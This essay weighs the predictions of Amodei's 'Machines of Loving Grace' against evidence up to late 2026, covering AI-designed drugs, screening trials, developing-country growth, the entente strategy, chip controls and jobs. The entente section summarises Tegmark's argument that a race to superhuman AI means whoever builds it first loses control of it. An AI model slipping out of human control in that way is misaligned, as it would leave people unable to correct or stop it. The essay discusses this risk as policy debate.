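The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. It is being developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, published in Nature Medicine, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger and longer trial is needed to test whether the benefit is real.

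Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had got further by the end of 2025, when its owner Takeda reported that it had beaten placebo in two large phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how the term is defined. Other drugs have disappointed. Recursion, one of the most prominent AI drug companies, dropped its lead drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels in 2025, when longer-term results failed to confirm an earlier promising sign.

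Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted such results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, which mostly tests safety, and about 40% passed phase 2, which looks for a first sign that the drug works. The trade group BIO puts the usual rates for 2011 to 2020 at 52% and 29%. If AI-discovered drugs kept passing at these higher rates and did as well as other drugs in phase 3 and regulatory review, about 18% of those entering trials would reach patients, compared with 8% for drugs in general. That is close to Narasimhan's estimate. But only about ten AI-discovered drugs had finished phase 2, so one or two more failures would have erased most of their advantage in that phase.

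Better odds of success don't make any single trial shorter, and some of the strongest AI groups have yet to run one. Isomorphic Labs, the AI drug company that Hassabis runs for Google alongside DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November but had not begun any human trials as of December 4, 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In the same coverage, Pfizer's chief scientist, Chris Boshoff, says the company uses AI "for everything" and hopes to double the number of drugs that succeed in late-stage studies, but he cautions that "this isn't solved in a day by AI."

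### Breast screening and therapy

The strongest evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. When AI helped radiologists read mammograms, screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could easily be chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

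The software only reads scans, so it is far from a "country of geniuses." The trial also illustrates latency. It began enrolling women in 2021, and the researchers then had to wait to see who developed cancer between screenings. The full results took nearly five years to appear, even though the tool involved no new drug or surgery. The trial has not yet shown that fewer women die.

The best-known test in mental health is Heinz and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, giving about half of them a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and putting the rest on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among those who used it. But people on a waiting list get no attention, which makes almost any treatment look good by comparison. Staff also watched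 the conversations in case something went wrong. The trial supports Amodei's idea of an AI coach, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist. It has no bearing on his harder prediction, that AI could help cure conditions such as schizophrenia.

### Health statistics and the prediction tracker

The number of new drugs approved each year has not risen so far, though it eventually should if medicine has sped up several times over. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 55 new drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. BIO found that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years from its first human trial to approval, so most of those drugs entered trials long before modern AI. Approval counts are therefore weak evidence about AI's effect, and will be for years.

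Cancer deaths are falling more slowly than Amodei assumed. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* reports a 34% fall in the US cancer death rate between 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3% a year, compared with his 2%. At that pace, a 95% reduction would take about 230 years rather than nearly 150. US life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, but that was only about two months more than in 2019, before the pandemic. These figures stop well before the AI of 2026, so they are best treated as a baseline for measuring any later speed-up.

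The independent website AI Progress Tracker tries to follow the forecast more directly. On November 30, 2026, its *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* put the world 18% of the way to the future the essay describes. That figure is the average of 18 scores out of 100, one for each prediction the site takes from the essay. Preventing infectious disease scores highest, at 31. Cancer gets 20, a doubled lifespan gets 10, and 20% annual growth in developing countries scores lowest, at 5.

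Every Monday a script collects the week's news, and an AI model decides whether any of it should change a score. A score can rise only if AI had a direct, named role and the evidence is solid, such as a peer-reviewed study or a regulator's decision. Announcements and animal studies never count, so the Mithril mouse results couldn't raise a score, but the Swedish screening trial could. No score can move by more than three points in a week.

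The rules are sensible protection against hype, but the site itself calls the scores a judgment, "not a measurement". The rules don't define what it means to be 20% of the way to curing cancer. It can't mean a fifth of the hoped-for fall in deaths since the essay appeared, because deaths haven't fallen that much. The average also gives improving concentration the same weight as curing cancer.

The scoring rules are also lopsided, because a score can rise only because of AI but can fall for any reason. In the latest check, infectious disease lost two points because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, even though the headline of the same news story was that measles deaths had reached a historic low. Vaccination failures aren't evidence about what powerful AI could do. And a score of 18 doesn't show that the forecast is behind schedule, because the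 period it covers hasn't started.

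## What does the essay expect for poverty, government and work, and how has that fared?

Amodei is less confident in his forecasts for poverty, government and work than in his medical forecasts. The medical forecasts depend mostly on experiments, while the others depend more on what governments and employers decide. Growth in the poorest countries is far below the rate he hopes for, and the best Chinese AI models trail the American ones by only months. Studies of jobs have found some early harm to young workers, but far less than he later warned of.

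### Twenty per cent growth

Amodei compares yearly output of about $2,000 a person in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions. He credits the roughly 10% yearly growth of several East Asian economies in the late 20th century to planners who made a few good choices, such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. The other half comes from technology spreading by itself, as mobile phones did in Africa, and from healthier people getting more done.

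Amodei says this growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per person to China's current level in five to ten years. China's is about $13,000. The table starts from his figure of $2,000 per person for the region and compares his scenario with annual growth of 2% per person, which the World Bank forecasts there for 2027 and 2028.

| Years of growth | 20% a year, population constant | 20% a year, population growing 2.5% | 2% a year per person |
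|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | $4,400 | $2,200 |
| 10 | $12,400 | $9,700 | $2,400 |

Even with no population growth, the region would only come close to China's level after ten years. With its population growing by 2.5% a year, it would need about twelve. The currencies of fast-growing countries often gain value, which could close some of the gap in dollars, but not enough for the region to reach China's level in five years.

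Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass today's American level of GDP per person. Ten years of 20% growth makes an economy about 6.2 times as large, so a country would have to start above $12,000 a person to pass that level. China would do so, but India, which starts at about $2,700, would reach only $17,000.

Adding the two halves together is also doubtful, because East Asia's 10% growth already owed much to imported technology, so Amodei partly counts the same source of growth twice. Fast growth also needs factories, roads and power stations. Countries typically have capital worth two or three times their yearly output, and if that had to grow as fast as the economy, they would need to invest 40% to 60% of their income every year. AI might help them get more from each factory, but they would still have to build the factories.

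The most serious objection is that poor countries may no longer be able to follow East Asia's route to wealth, which was to move farm workers into factories that exported cheap goods. The economist Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) found that many developing countries now run out of factory jobs sooner, and at lower incomes, than earlier industrialisers did. Robots run by powerful AI could close that route altogether. Amodei concedes that automation is a problem for countries that haven't industrialised, and leaves it to economists and policymakers. He might reply that cheap expert advice for every farm and clinic could open a different route, but no country has yet grown rich that way.

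Amodei has since described the scenario less carefully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls suggesting that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year "may be possible", but he doesn't mention that the 20% was for developing countries or that he had called it a dream.

Growth today is far below 20%. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that the World Bank expects sub-Saharan Africa's economy to grow by 4.3% in 2026, too little to reduce extreme poverty much. A model by the research organisation RAND also suggests that 20% is ambitious. In its scenarios for 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limits AI to tools.

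Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war*, reports that some African economies are already benefiting from soaring prices for minerals used in technologies such as AI. This is not how Amodei hopes AI will help, and he praised East Asian planners for not relying on this kind of resource wealth.

People in poor countries also use AI less. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used it in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones, and that the gap was widening. According to allAfrica, the World Bank thinks AI could raise productivity in Africa, but only with more reliable electricity, cheaper internet access and better digital skills, among other things. Mobile phones need only an occasional charge, so their spread is an encouraging precedent for chatbots but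 not for automated factories, which need a steady power supply.

### Getting cures to poor countries

Amodei has several reasons to hope that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries in time. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and he thinks AI could help plan such campaigns and deliver supplies better. Some inventions would also be easier to distribute. A one-dose malaria vaccine would save health workers from treating every new infection. Scientists could also release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading a disease, which wouldn't require reaching millions of patients one by one.

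HIV treatment shows how ambitious Amodei's timetable is. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, and UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported that 2016 was the first year when more than half of people with the virus received treatment. That took 20 years, despite one of the largest aid efforts in history. The CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease may be even harder to distribute, because its American list price is $2.2 million and most babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa.

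Polio and measles persist even though both have cheap vaccines. The essay describes polio as nearly eradicated, with under 100 cases a year. That was true of the wild virus, though its cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024, and strains descended from the oral vaccine paralysed hundreds more people over those two years. Measles has had a vaccine since the 1960s, and annual deaths fell 88% between 2000 and 2024, but it still killed about 95,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization.

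AI could find villages that vaccinators have missed, but it can't make a war zone safe or force parents to trust a vaccine. Amodei calls the refusal of beneficial technology the "opt-out problem" and suspects it will fade. The measles outbreaks that ended the United States' elimination status are a reason to doubt that.

Money is a more immediate problem. Amodei said that spreading the benefits would take a "huge effort" from donors and governments, but so far donors are cutting aid. Kurtenbach reports that aid to Africa fell sharply in 2025 and that the International Monetary Fund expects another 12% drop in 2026. In June the World Bank (2026) warned that falling aid would probably worsen health crises such as the recent Ebola outbreak.

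### The entente strategy

Amodei expects AI to improve health but sees no built-in tendency for it to favour democracy, because both sides of a political conflict can use AI, while a tumour can't use it to resist treatment. In January he added that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. An army of AI-controlled drones would remove that need.

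He also doubts that progress leads to freedom on its own. American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. He therefore proposes an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, improve its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its rivals would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

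Amodei calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also imagines an AI that autocracies can't block and that coaches dissidents as skilfully as Srđa Popović, who helped overthrow the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, published the best-known objection the same month. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the strategy would almost guarantee a race with China in which both sides neglect safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race" because neither side knows how to control an AI smarter than people. Whoever built one first would lose control of it, and everyone would suffer.

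Tegmark would rather see each country set safety standards for AI, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that people can control, but could build more general systems only after proving, with numbers, that they were safe. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow. Some readers replied that defining tool AI as controllable AI does not solve the main difficulty, since nobody has shown how to prove that a very capable system is controllable.

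In the January essay, Amodei answers that China wouldn't stop. He sees no way to enforce an agreement, so autocracies would carry on if democracies paused. Denying them chips could hold them back for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

The disagreement is about which danger is greater. Suppose racing increases the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 30%. If a permanent dictatorship would be just as bad, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of dictatorship by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control, or that dictatorship is very likely without a race, will side with Amodei. Tegmark rejects outright the view that AI is easy to control.

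His objection is strong against "scaling quickly" but much weaker against chip controls, which slow one side without requiring the other to speed up. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. In January Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking the whole industry to do so, which moves him some way towards Tegmark's position.

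Current Affairs criticizes the strategy on different grounds, calling Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". This is partly unfair, because he counts democratic governments, and AI companies such as his own, among those who might abuse AI to seize power. He also wants firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. But the entente would give democratic governments an enormous military advantage before anyone knew whether those limits would hold.

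### Chips, models and democracy in late 2026

The lead Amodei wanted has not appeared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The real gap is probably wider, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released and running millions of copies takes a huge number of chips. Even so, a gap this size is hard to turn into a few years of extra caution.

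Chip controls haven't had a full test, because Chinese companies could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad. That suggests well-enforced controls would work, although smuggling is also a problem. Congress was still considering stricter rules in early December.

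China's government has also given Tegmark's argument some support. In November its economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, and an essay in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make it harder to assume that China would race regardless of the danger, though they don't prove that it would accept a verified limit.

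Democracy was already declining when Amodei wrote the essay. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Powerful AI can't have caused that decline, but it means the coalition would begin with fewer potential members and much less momentum than democracies had in 1991.

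### Comparative advantage and wages

If AI can do every job better than people, it might seem that nobody would hire a person. The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each does the work that costs it the least other work, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each do two tasks:

| Worker | Contracts drafted per hour | Customer calls handled per hour |
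|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI is better at both calls and contracts, but a person who spends an hour on five calls frees half an hour of the AI's time, enough to draft 50 contracts. If an hour of AI time costs $200, that person saves the company $100 and could earn a good wage.

Amodei believes this will protect workers at first. He also argues that when AI does 90% of a job, people can focus on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. Their pay could rise, and new jobs could appear around the parts AI can't do. He expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for some time.

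This works only if customers want much more of the product. If they want three times as much, a company whose staff have become ten times as productive needs only 30% of those staff. Removing 90% of the effort also often leaves a bottleneck in the rest of the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

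The protection fails when AI becomes cheap. If an hour of AI time costs $1 in the example above, the person's five calls save the company 50 cents. Comparative advantage still holds, but nobody can live on that wage, and the cost of managing the worker could easily exceed the saving, a point Amodei makes about "tiny transaction costs". Readers commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, also noted that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat.

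Wages could hold up for longer if computing power stays scarce, because companies would then save their AI for its most valuable uses. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Demand would have to grow just as fast to keep it scarce.

### Meaning without paid work

Amodei finds the economic problem harder than the question of meaning. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't bother them much. He enjoys swimming and video games, which have no economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. People could still spend years on difficult projects that an AI could do better.

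Unemployment usually makes people unhappier than the lost income alone would explain. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their days had hardly changed. Part of the pain of unemployment apparently comes from failing to do what society expects, which supports Amodei's view that people could learn to separate their worth from their work.

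Jobs also give people power. In January Amodei wrote that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, and that without this leverage democracy's "implicit social contract" might stop working. A generous basic income wouldn't solve this problem, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' work could take the income away.

### The warning about entry-level jobs

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the warning in January 2026 and said he would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market adapting as it did to earlier machines. When farms mechanised, workers moved to factories, but AI is improving at law, finance and consulting at the same time, so a graduate who can't find work in one may not find it in the others. AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

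The warning is compatible with part of the 2024 essay, because half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while experienced staff become more productive and other people find physical work. But in 2024 Amodei thought AI might "level the playing field" between workers, and by 2026 he feared it would replace the least able first and leave them as an "underclass". He seems to have changed his mind about who gains, with good reason, since in the earlier essay he gave little thought to how beginners would get experience once AI did the easy work.

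There is some evidence of early harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The study controlled for shocks that affected whole companies, but interest rates also rose in that period and technology firms reversed their pandemic hiring, so AI may not explain all of the decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies predate the much stronger agents of 2026. Even the American decline is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

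National figures are harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This rules out a sudden productivity boom, but not Amodei's warning about entry-level office work. If such work makes up a tenth of all hours worked, losing half of it with no loss of output would raise output per hour by about 5%. Spread over five years, that would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which normal fluctuations could hide.

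Workers' share of income looks more worrying. The International Business Times reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year the share falls below half since records began in 1929. But the share has been drifting down since about 1970, long before modern AI. It can also fall when profits rise quickly, even if nobody loses a job. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, partly because of heavy company spending on building AI. For now, that spending is easier to see in the national figures than any work AI has taken over.
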